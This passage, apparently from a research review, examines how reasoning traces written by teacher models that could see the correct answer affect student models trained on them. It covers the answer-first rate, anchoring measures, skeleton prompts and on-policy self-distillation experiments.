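Answer-conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so a student trained on them might do badly only because it had learned to stop reasoning too soon. Lee and colleagues checked this by cutting each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and training a new student on the shortened traces. It scored 95.0, almost as high as the student trained on the full traces, even though the cuts removed the endings of many sound traces.

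Part of the loss comes from unfinished answers. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, points out that an unfinished derivation scores zero whatever it contains, so a single accuracy figure combines failures to finish with wrong answers. On the problems that both of Lee's students finished, the gap was between 7 and 10 points, compared with about 16 on the whole test. This suggests that the answer-conditioned student reasoned worse and also failed to finish more often. Raising the token limit didn't eliminate the gap, which peaked at a limit of about 8,000 tokens and was still there at 32,000.

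Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt while keeping the answer visible. There were four versions:

- The original version requested reasoning that reaches the answer.
- Two neutral versions showed the answer without that request.
- A derive-first version told the teacher to work from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end.

They attribute the damage mainly to asking the teacher to justify the answer, and much less to the teacher seeing it. The derive-first instruction recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy without discarding any examples. That makes it an easy fix for a developer who has to show the answer, but a teacher told to work from scratch evidently still doesn't behave as if it had never seen the answer.

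### The line that states the answer

The clearest difference between the two sets of traces was where the answer first appeared. Lee and colleagues define the answer-first rate as the share of traces that state the correct answer within the first 20% of the reasoning:

$$\text{AFR} = \frac{\text{traces stating the correct answer in the first 20\%}}{\text{all traces}}$$

The rate was about 47% for the answer-conditioned traces and 26% for the answer-blind ones. Within the first 5% of the reasoning, the answer had already appeared in 42% of the answer-conditioned traces and 13% of the answer-blind ones. An answer can appear early without the reasoning being a rationalisation, because the problem may be easy or the answer may be a number like 2 that turns up in the first few lines anyway.

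To see whether these traces caused the harm, Lee and colleagues split the answer-conditioned set into 438 traces that stated the answer early and 497 that didn't, and trained a student on each group. The early group might have contained easier problems, so they trained two more students on the answer-blind traces for the same problems. The MATH-500 scores from the first run were as follows.

| Training traces | 438 problems with an early answer | 497 problems without one |
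|---|---|---|
| Answer-conditioned | 64.2 | 86.2 |
| Answer-blind, same problems | 94.0 | 94.8 |

The answer-blind students scored about the same on both groups, so the choice of problems can't explain much. Compared with those controls, the traces with an early answer lowered scores by 29.8 points and the others by 8.6. In two more runs with the answer-conditioned traces, the gaps between the groups were 13 and 18 points instead of 22. Discarding the early-answer traces would prevent most of the damage, but an 8.6-point loss is still large for traces that look like ordinary derivations.

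Lee and colleagues deleted the one line that first stated the answer from each of the 438 early-answer traces, typically about 300 characters or 1.4% of the text. They left the rest of each trace unchanged, all of which the teacher had written with the answer in view. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points.

One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning taught the student to state an answer before working it out. The teacher could do this safely because the answer was in its prompt, but a student facing a new problem can only guess, and may then write its reasoning to fit the guess. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization* (2026) describes an answer fixed in advance as an anchor that shapes the entire explanation. Other experiments measure this effect directly.

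The students' reasoning traces give this explanation some support. On MATH-500, with no answer in the prompt, the student trained on the full answer-conditioned set stated its eventual answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. But the answer-conditioned student also wrote longer traces, so the first fifth covered more text. When Lee and colleagues counted only a fixed number of opening characters, on problems both students got right, the difference shrank to between 2 and 4 percentage points. The deletion experiment is better evidence for this explanation.

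### Other teachers, students and subjects

In the experiments so far, the same model wrote the traces and learned from them. Lee and colleagues then varied the subject matter, the student and the teacher.

| Setting | Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | MBPP+ | 68.3 | 58.8 |
| Programming | HumanEval+ | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B teacher, Qwen3-1.7B student | MATH-500 | 85.7 | 78.9 |
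| Llama-Nemotron-8B teacher, Qwen3-8B student | MATH-500 | 94.0 | 79.2 |
| GLM-Z1-9B teacher, Qwen3-8B student | MATH-500 | 93.0 | 82.8 |
| Original Qwen3-8B students | GPQA-Diamond | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Original Qwen3-8B students | MMLU | 54.8 | 54.0 |

The two results with teachers from other model families are the most useful because they show that the loss doesn't depend on a model training on its own text. Cutting the GLM teacher's answer-blind traces to the length of the matching answer-seen traces left the student at 90.9, still well above the 82.8 from training on the answer-seen traces.

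In programming, the "answer" was a complete reference program, so the teacher saw far more than a final number. The teacher reproduced a fragment of that program early in 13.0% of the answer-conditioned traces and 1.3% of the answer-blind ones. The drop on MBPP+ appeared in all three runs. The drop on HumanEval+ was about as large but less certain, at 1.6 standard errors.

The result for the smaller student, which has 1.7 billion parameters, is weak. In two of three runs it scored 16.8 and 4.0 points lower with answer-conditioned traces than with answer-blind ones, and in the other it scored 0.2 points higher. It had also scored 92.6 before this training, so even the answer-blind traces from the larger model in the same family made it worse.

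There was no reliable difference on the multiple-choice tests. Lee and colleagues say this is because such questions need little derivation. That may be right, but the original Qwen3-8B scored only 41.9 on GPQA-Diamond and 54.9 on MMLU under the same conditions. Those scores are low for a model that gets 95% on MATH-500, so the test set-up may not have prompted much reasoning.

Lee and colleagues also used answer-conditioned traces much as STaR does, adding them only for problems where the model had failed without seeing the answer. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 when trained only on the successful answer-blind traces and 91.2 when trained on both kinds, with answer-conditioned traces making up 45.8% of the combined data. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the scores were 92.2 and 90.7. These drops are smaller than in the matched experiment, perhaps because the added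 traces covered problems missing from the answer-blind set.

### Predicting the loss before training

Some teachers change their writing a great deal when they see the answer, and others barely change it. Lee and colleagues measured this by subtracting a model's answer-first rate without the answer from its rate with the answer:

$$\Delta\text{AFR} = \text{AFR}_{\text{answer-conditioned}} - \text{AFR}_{\text{answer-blind}}$$

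For Qwen3-8B, the difference is 20.8 percentage points. It can be computed without fine-tuning, from the known answers and a sample of traces under each prompt. The researchers then trained each of eight models on its own traces of both kinds and compared the loss on MATH-500 with this difference. For four of the models, they recorded a prediction before evaluating the fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Trained on answer-blind | Trained on answer-conditioned | Loss | Predicted loss |
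|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 | |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 | 17.4 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 11.0 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 | |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 9.3 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | −0.2 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 | |

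The correlation between the rise in the answer-first rate and the loss of accuracy is 0.96. A straight line through the eight points has a slope close to 1, so each extra percentage point in the rate goes with roughly one point of lost accuracy. The advance predictions are more convincing than the correlation, because a line drawn after the results are known can always look good. All four actual losses were larger than predicted but fell within the stated margin of about 9 points either way, which is wide for models whose whole loss is around 10 points.

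Eight models is also a very small sample. Five of them use Qwen's base models, and six of the rows come from a single training run. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.79 to 0.99. Models that were stronger to begin with also tended to lose more. The correlation remains after adjusting for this, but such adjustments are unreliable with so little data.

A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest rise, 45.5 points, which implied a loss of 47.4. Lee and colleagues left it out because both of its fine-tuned versions fell below 5% on MATH-500, including the one trained on answer-blind traces. Excluding it was reasonable, but it means nobody knows whether the line holds for the models that react most strongly to seeing an answer.

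The measure estimates how much a developer would lose by showing a particular teacher the answer. It does not rank teachers that never see the answer, so choosing among them requires other measures. The Llama student of R1 has the best value in the table, but its score fell from 77.8 to 65.8 after it was trained on its own answer-blind traces.

### How far the result reaches

The matched experiment is unusually well controlled, but most of it uses one set of 935 maths problems and models with no more than 14 billion parameters. Its main student also had little room to improve on MATH-500, so the experiment was much better suited to detecting harm from the answer-conditioned traces than any benefit.

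Lee and colleagues include one student with apparent room to improve, the 7-billion-parameter student of R1. Its score rose from 79.6 to 89.7 with answer-blind traces and to 82.4 with answer-conditioned ones. But DeepSeek reported 92.8 for the same model on the same test. The 14-billion-parameter and Llama students also started below DeepSeek's figures for them, by about 6 and 11 points. If the test conditions lowered these models' starting scores, some of the apparent improvement may reflect adjustment to those conditions rather than better reasoning. How answer-conditioned traces affect a weak student remains mostly untested here.

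Nobody appears to have independently repeated the matched experiment. The closest comparison is *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo et al., 2026), published four months earlier. It used the same 7-billion-parameter student of R1 and trained it on 800 of the model's own correct responses. One version learned from responses the model wrote without seeing the answer, and the other from responses it wrote with a full correct solution in its prompt.

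| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| Answer-blind responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

The pattern matches Lee's, and the losses are larger. But the solution in the prompt included a complete earlier reasoning trace, which the model could compress instead of solving the problem itself. Its responses averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for the answer-blind ones, and Kim and colleagues did not match the lengths.

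Kim and colleagues offer a different explanation: the student loses the habit of expressing doubt. When the model worked on 100 hard problems without seeing the answers, its responses contained an average of 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". When it saw the full solutions, the average fell to 8.8. In a separate experiment, they penalised ten such words during reinforcement learning. Performance fell, but by less than when the model learned from a teacher that had the solution.

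Lee's deletion result is hard to explain by a loss of expressions of doubt, because removing one line restored most of the accuracy without adding any words like "wait". The two studies may have found different kinds of damage because their teachers were given different information. When Kim and colleagues put only the final write-up of the solution in the prompt, without its reasoning, the model wrote almost as much as it did with no help and used nearly as many words of doubt. Lee's maths experiment gave the teacher only the final answer, which contains even less to copy.

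Showing the teacher the answer can also weaken on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) compares a teacher that had the correct answer in its prompt with one that had a learned prompt containing no answer. The student gained 2.0 points in one subject area and 0.3 in maths with the first teacher, and 9.9 and 8.1 with the second. The teachers differed in more than their access to the answer, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Clearer evidence comes from a second test, in which the researchers replaced the correct option, C, with A in the teacher's prompt. The teacher then argued that A was correct and that this ruled out the others.

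### Cases where the answer helped

Several studies suggest the opposite, mostly on questions that the model could not solve unaided. In *RAVR*, Lin and colleagues took 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed eight times each, gave it the answers, and asked it to think aloud without revealing that it already knew them. GPT-5 judged the reasoning coherent more than half the time. When they built this into reinforcement learning, the model scored 40.9 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 35.4 for a strong standard method. Their training also pulls the answer-conditioned and answer-blind distributions towards each other, which addresses part of the mismatch between $Q$ and $P$.

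Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) report similar benefits in *ExPO* for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the hardest problems in MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. They had the model explain the correct answer, then used the explanation as a positive example in reinforcement learning and in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. These explanations worked better than expert-written solutions. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the model assigns its own wording a higher probability and so learns from it more easily, while having the answer keeps its explanations closer to correct reasoning than its failed attempts.

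These results are compatible with Lee's. The matched experiment compared each answer-conditioned trace with a correct answer-blind trace for the same problem. For a problem the model always fails, the alternative is an expert's solution or no positive example. Reinforcement learning may also limit the harm, since the model keeps attempting questions without the answer and a habit of early guessing would lower its reward. Lee's STaR-style experiment included failed problems and still found harm, but its students were already good at the test. The disagreement is mostly about weak models on hard problems, where a matched fine-tuning experiment would be most informative.

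Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, providing the physical set-up in five ways, including hints and a teacher's derivation. This help changed the model during training, but Yang found no clear benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems.

A more careful approach keeps the answer from the model that writes the trace. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, gave reference solutions to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked the teacher's progress on competition problems. When the teacher got stuck, the system cut the trace back to its last useful paragraph and inserted a hint in the teacher's style. Hints ranged from naming only the next goal to carrying out the single step that was blocking progress, after which the teacher had to continue from there.

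A 4-billion-parameter student trained on these hinted traces scored 64.4% on three years of AIME problems, compared with 60.6% for a student trained on the teacher's unaided traces. Its average mark on olympiad proofs rose from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7. The unaided set included failed attempts, which accounts for some of its disadvantage, but filtering them out left only 768 traces, and a student trained on those scored 59.9% on AIME. The hints were meant to increase the number of problems covered, and the hinted set had 2,009 traces, so its advantage may come partly from this wider coverage.

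## Measuring how far a trace depends on the answer, and reducing it

Lee and colleagues found many of the harmful traces by checking whether the correct answer appeared near the start. This check works for maths problems with a short final answer, but it works less well when the answer is several paragraphs long, and it can miss traces that rely on the answer without quoting it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures for such cases, called lexical, trajectory and probabilistic anchoring. In the formulas below, $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the answer the teacher saw, and $R$ is the trace it wrote.

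### Three measures of anchoring

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the trace. It ignores common function words and any word that already appears in the question:

$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\,\min(n_R(w),\, n_A(w))}{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\, n_A(w)}$$

Here $n_R(w)$ and $n_A(w)$ count how often word $w$ occurs in the trace and in the answer, and $\text{idf}(w)$ gives rarer words more weight. A trace that contains all of the answer's distinctive words scores 1.

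Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier each token of the trace is to predict for a model that can see the answer. It uses entropy, $H$, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it is certain of one:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H(\text{next token} \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\text{next token} \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\Big]$$

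Suppose a trace has four tokens. At the first, a model without the answer assigns equal probability to four continuations, an entropy of 2 bits. With the answer, it assigns equal probability to only two, an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is 1 bit. At the second token, the answer narrows two equally likely continuations to one, so the difference is again 1 bit. Grammar determines the third token either way, and at the fourth the entropy is the same with and without the answer, so both differences are 0. The average is 0.5 bits per token. A student trained on this trace has to learn to assign high probability to the first two tokens without seeing the answer that made them easy to choose.

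Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction and measures how much the trace helps to predict the answer. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability that a model gives to each token of the answer. Then

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}$$

with any result below 0 counted as 0. If the answer's tokens carry 2 bits of surprise on average before the model reads the trace and 1.5 bits afterwards, the score is 0.25.

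A high probabilistic score isn't always a fault, since a sound derivation of "12" makes "12" almost certain and scores close to 1. The measure suits open-ended requests better, because they have many good responses and honest reasoning shouldn't predict the exact wording of one. Trajectory anchoring addresses the actual problem most directly, because it compares the conditions the teacher wrote under with those the student will have to write under.

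### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

A developer who has to show the teacher an answer might tell it not to reveal that answer. Peng and colleagues tested two such instructions. The milder one forbade the model to reveal or hint at the solution in its explanation. The stronger one also banned any sign that the model had seen the solution, and threatened punishment by "the Almighty Ruler".

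Peng and colleagues took real user requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had Qwen3-Max write a polished response to each. Qwen3-4B-Thinking then wrote traces leading to those responses. The scores below come from 5,000 examples per method. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is roughly the level of answer-blind traces and 50 is the median of the four methods.

| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
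|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer-conditioned traces | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Guided by a skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Both instructions slightly reduced the number of answer words in the trace, but the stronger one raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.7. Before rescaling, the entropy gap rose from about 0.32 to 0.35. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. The model may have to keep consulting the answer to avoid mentioning it. They list ways to check this inside the model, such as measuring its attention to the answer while it writes, but have not tried them.

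The effect is also fragile. With Qwen3-8B in place of the 4-billion-parameter model, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.4 under the stronger instruction. An earlier version of the paper used a different measure, on which the increase mostly disappeared once Peng and colleagues corrected for the level in answer-blind traces. When two judge models rated how answer-driven the traces looked, one rated them slightly better under the milder instruction and the other slightly worse. The evidence that hiding the answer fails to remove the dependence is much stronger than the evidence that it increases the dependence.

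Lee and colleagues had more success with their derive-first prompt, perhaps because telling a model what to do works better than telling it what to avoid. The tasks also differed, since Lee's teacher was given a short mathematical answer and Peng's was given a complete response. Nobody seems to have tested both prompts on the same questions.

### Writing a skeleton first

In Peng and colleagues' own remedy, the teacher first writes a skeleton, which is a numbered list of steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description of what to do. The description should name the operation without its result, so "calculate the ratio" is allowed and "calculate 0.5" is not. The teacher then writes the full trace by following the skeleton.

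A skeleton can carry only limited information about the answer. With eight possible tags, each step's tag conveys at most 3 bits, so the tags of a ten-step skeleton convey at most 30, plus whatever the number of steps and the descriptions reveal. Peng and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. But the teacher still has the answer in its prompt when it writes the trace, and the bound doesn't cover information it takes directly from the prompt. When Peng and colleagues swapped the visible answer for another and regenerated the traces, the skeleton-guided ones changed almost as much as the ordinary ones (0.86 compared with 0.90 on a measure of differing content words). They did not report the obvious next test, which is to remove the answer once the skeleton is finished.

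The skeletons lowered all three anchoring scores and also helped students. For the training experiments, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote traces for 100,000 LMArena requests. A further version fine-tuned this teacher to produce skeletons reliably, because a prompted model sometimes omitted tags or put results in the plan. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult open-ended requests with model-graded answers, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on ordinary answer-conditioned traces, 56.3 with skeletons and 59.5 with skeletons from the fine-tuned teacher. When the fine-tuned teacher mixed the skeleton into the reasoning instead of finishing it first, the score fell from 59.5 to 52.2.

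Hiding the answer gave mixed results. The stronger instruction raised Qwen3-8B's ArenaHard score to 52.8 but lowered its score on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations, from 38.2 to 33.0.

Peng and colleagues also tested the students on subjects far from the training data.

| Training traces | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond |
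|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 70.0 | 58.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| Ordinary answer-conditioned | 33.3 | 49.5 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Told to hide the answer | 35.0 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Told more forcefully | 33.3 | 51.2 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| Skeleton | 40.0 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 62.7 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned teacher | 44.2 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 65.2 |

The fall from 70.0 to 33.3 cannot be attributed to answer-conditioned traces, because the table has no matched student trained on answer-blind traces. Lee and colleagues had such a student, so they could attribute their 16-point loss to answer conditioning. Here, the training data contained nothing comparable to competition mathematics, and fine-tuning a reasoning model on 100,000 chat requests could lower its AIME score whatever the source of the traces and whether or not they were conditioned on the answer.

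Peng and colleagues ran an answer-blind comparison on a smaller set of 16,000 requests. Training on traces written without the answer gave an ArenaHard score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for ordinary answer-conditioned traces. The difference of about one point suggests that much of the fall on AIME came from the choice of training data. The comparison isn't exact, because a teacher that doesn't see the answer also arrives at its own response instead of the polished one.

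The gain from 33.3 to 44.2 is easier to interpret because both students trained on the same kind of data. It amounts to about three of the exam's 30 problems. A different skeleton teacher brought the score to 45.0. Even the best repair left Qwen3-8B 25 points below its score before this training, so a developer who wanted to preserve the model's mathematical ability would have done better not to train it on this data.

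### When the teacher only scores

On-policy distillation can have the same problem even though the student writes every word and the teacher only supplies probabilities, because those probabilities depend on what is in the teacher's prompt. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is usually a frozen copy of the student with a worked solution added to its prompt. This is appealing because it doesn't require a larger teacher. At the start of training the two models have the same weights, so if they also run in the same mode, every difference between their probabilities comes from the solution.

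The teacher's argument for a planted wrong option in *One Student, Many Teachers* came from a larger test. The researchers planted a random wrong answer for each multiple-choice question and counted how often the teacher's written reasoning ended with that answer. This happened on 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions.

As with planted hints, some matches would happen by chance. If this teacher spread its usual errors evenly over the three wrong options, it would match the planted option about 13 or 14% of the time. A second teacher, with a learned prompt but no answer, matched it 15.9% and 12.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

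So the first teacher was often justifying what it had been given. The samples are small, and the researchers did not try the probe on mathematics, where a teacher given only a final number has the most reasoning to invent. The probe also differs from training, because the teacher writes its own text in the probe but scores the student's text in training.

The effect on students in the same paper was less clear. The gains of 2.0 and 0.3 points given earlier for the answer-conditioned teacher show how much more closely the student's most likely next tokens matched the teacher's. With that teacher, the accuracy of the student, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, rose from 29.3% to 30.3% in science and from 16.4% to 20.6% in maths. The teacher that wasn't given the answer raised it to 51.0% in both. With Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as the student, however, the answer-conditioned teacher raised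 maths accuracy from 55.2% to 62.0%, which tied for the best result in that comparison.

### Better solvers that teach worse

The reason to give the teacher a solution is that it will then know more than the student. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the teacher's problem-solving separately from its student's. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 725 competition problems and counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. They then used the model with each kind of help as a teacher and tested the students on AIME 2025 with no help in the prompt.

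| Help in the teacher's prompt | Problems the teacher solved | Student on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 66% (original student) |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

All three kinds of help made the model much better at solving problems, but all three students scored below the original model. The differences on AIME are one to three problems, so the students' ranking means little.

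The students sometimes referred to "the given solution" when the prompt contained only a question, which suggests what they had picked up. *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in other models and calls it reference hallucination.

Du and colleagues looked for its source in the teacher. Only about 3% of tokens had a large gap between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities, but those tokens accounted for 52% of the total gap. They also had the teacher continue writing from points of strong disagreement. Within the first 16 tokens of these continuations, they counted 507 explicit references to the teacher's hidden notes and 64 recognisable attempts to correct an error. Some of the strongest feedback therefore came from places where the teacher went on to cite something the student couldn't see.

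Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found another gap between solving and teaching. On problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 12 times without help, seeing the solution raised its accuracy from 1% to 64%. The solution also helped the model recover when it had to continue from a student's mistake. But when asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, models of three sizes that could see the full solution flagged only 13% to 26% of those that contained an error. A teacher can reach the right answer by following the solution, without identifying where the student went wrong. Qiu and Agarwal also tested whether the teacher's token probabilities respond to errors that its stated judgements miss. In most settings, these probabilities differed from the student's about as much on correct attempts as on incorrect ones.

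### Fewer second thoughts

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the solution itself does harm. The researchers trained five models that write long reasoning traces and tested them on two AIME exams and HMMT, another high-school competition. All five lost between 0.8 and 6.4 points of accuracy. The researchers then kept a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student fixed and changed its teacher.

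| Teacher | Solution in its prompt | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student | Yes | 30.8 |

Showing the larger teacher the solution, the only difference between the two middle rows, turned a 2-point gain into a 2-point loss. Both runs trained on attempts of at most 4,096 tokens, so short training attempts can't explain the difference. A teacher that saw only the final answer did less damage than one that saw the full solution. This fits the fine-tuning study by Kim and colleagues, in which the teacher expressed less doubt when its prompt contained more of the solution.

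The loss appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. The trained models did as well as the originals or better with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, but with 32,000 or more they stopped earlier than the originals and generally scored lower. They had learned to be brief from a teacher that could be brief because it already had the solution.

The token scores show how this could happen. In one attempt that eventually reached the correct answer, the student wrote "but" and began to reconsider. The teacher with the solution gave that word a probability hundreds of thousands of times lower than the student did (a log-probability difference of 12.70). The student wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 2.54 times after training with the informed 8-billion-parameter teacher, and 3.79 times after training with the uninformed teacher. Kaur and colleagues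 caution that this pattern accompanies the loss of accuracy but may not be its main cause.

Chen and colleagues tried to fix both problems by shifting the teacher's internal activations while it scored, away from a pattern associated with citing the reference and towards one associated with reconsidering. Their students scored higher than those trained with the unedited teacher, and cited missing references and reconsidered about as often as the original models did. Du and colleagues instead limited the teacher's input to the steps the student had already reached and the next ones it was ready for, and gave less weight to feedback that seemed to rely on hidden information. On four competitions, their students solved 72.5% of problems within eight attempts, 6.7 points more than students trained with ordinary self-distillation.

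### Gains that don't need the solution

Self-distillation became popular because early papers reported improvements, but the results above seem to contradict those papers. Much of the conflict comes from the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, which produces a long trace before the reply and can be switched off. A teacher with thinking on has an advantage over a student with thinking off, whether or not the teacher also has a solution.

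Qiu and Agarwal varied the teacher's thinking mode and its access to the solution separately. The largest gains came when a thinking teacher scored a student that was trained and tested with thinking off. In that arrangement, showing the teacher the solution lowered the student's score at the end of training by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion one, compared with showing it only the problem. For the 1.7-billion model, the difference was too small to be reliable. Students of solution-aware teachers led by one or two points early in training, so a short experiment could have reached the opposite conclusion.

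*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also attributes most of the reported gains in maths to thinking mode. In *Privileged solutions or context-induced teacher behavior?*, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) replaced the solution with a worked example from a different problem. Substantial gains remained, according to Du and colleagues.

In programming, Adhinarta and colleagues found a simpler explanation for an influential method's reported advantage over reinforcement learning. The original evaluation used the same problems for training and testing, holding back only some of the test cases. When they split the problems into separate training and test sets, Qwen3-8B trained with the method gained 23.1 points on the training problems but lost 2.5 on new ones. Reinforcement learning raised the score on new problems by 3.7 points.

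Adhinarta and colleagues report that the solution barely changes the teacher's token probabilities, while Kaur and colleagues found that it makes the teacher strongly penalise words like "but". Both can be right, because a few tokens can account for most of the difference between teacher and student, as in Du's figures. The text being scored also matters. Adhinarta's example is an attempt written with thinking off, whereas Kaur's students were thinking. Qiu and Agarwal found that adding the solution increased the gap between a thinking teacher and its student almost twice as much when the student was thinking too. Kaur and colleagues also found that a 4-billion-parameter model, tested in thinking mode both times, lost about 6 points after training on its thinking attempts and almost nothing after training with thinking off.

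Thinking mode doesn't fully explain why students get worse. Du's student was an ordinary instruction-following model and still got worse, while two such models in Kaur's experiments improved slightly after training on a number puzzle. The two papers used different training problems and tests, and neither explains the discrepancy.

The best evidence that a solution can help comes from Purified OPSD, a corrected form of the method. It discounts the part of the teacher's preferences that comes from the solution alone and keeps the training target close to the original model's predictions. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with both teacher and student thinking. Without a solution, the two models would have been identical and the student would have learned nothing, so any gain had to depend on the solution. Students trained with the corrected method scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original models,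 while those trained with the standard method scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below. On OLMo, a model from a different family, the score was 55.8 before training, 52.4 after training with the standard method and 58.5 after training with the corrected one.

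## Experiments that train students on wrong, irrelevant or rewritten reasoning

Answer-conditioned traces usually still give a plausible argument for the right answer. Some researchers have instead trained students on correct answers paired with reasoning that was false or came from a different problem. In one set of experiments, this data helped students as much as correct reasoning did, though it should help very little if students learn by following the argument in a trace.

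### Search logs from the wrong maze

It is hard to check automatically whether reasoning in ordinary language is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by using the logs of a maze-solving algorithm called A* ("A star") as traces. The algorithm keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

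Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to square $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of steps from there to the goal, ignoring walls. For a goal at (4, 3), a square at (2, 1) that is one step from the start has $g = 1$ and $h = 2 + 2 = 4$, so $f = g + h = 5$. Each line of the log records the search adding a square to its list or finishing with one, along with the square's coordinates and its $g$ and $h$ values. A program can replay the log and reject it if, for example, the search enters a wall or finishes with a square it never added.

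The researchers trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch on 500,000 mazes, without any ordinary text. Some models learned from each maze's log followed by the correct path. For others, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each correct path followed a log from an unrelated maze. One model learned the paths without logs. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 new mazes of each type for which each model found a working path.

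| Test mazes | Trained on Wilson mazes, no log | Wilson, own log | Wilson, swapped log | Trained on random mazes, own log | Random, swapped log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| Cave | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

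The first three types are mazes without loops, named after the methods that generate them. Cave mazes have open spaces and loops, and random mazes have walls scattered over the grid.

On new Wilson mazes, adding swapped logs raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than adding correct logs did. Among the models trained on random mazes, the one trained with swapped logs did better on every test, and a second pair of training runs gave the same result. None of the logs these models generated was valid. The models typically started from the wrong square, explored some other maze, and then gave a correct path through the real one.

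One plausible explanation is that every extra token, whatever its content, gives a model another round of computation before it produces a path. A model trained on correct logs may also come to depend on its log, so a mistake in the log can spoil the path. Models trained on correct logs produced a malformed line in 31% to 36% of their logs, compared with 4% to 10% for models trained on swapped logs.

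Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than meaning. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy fell to 60.0% when they swapped three-quarters of the logs but recovered when they swapped all of them. In a mixed dataset, the log is sometimes informative and sometimes misleading, so a model does worse whether it relies on the log or ignores it.

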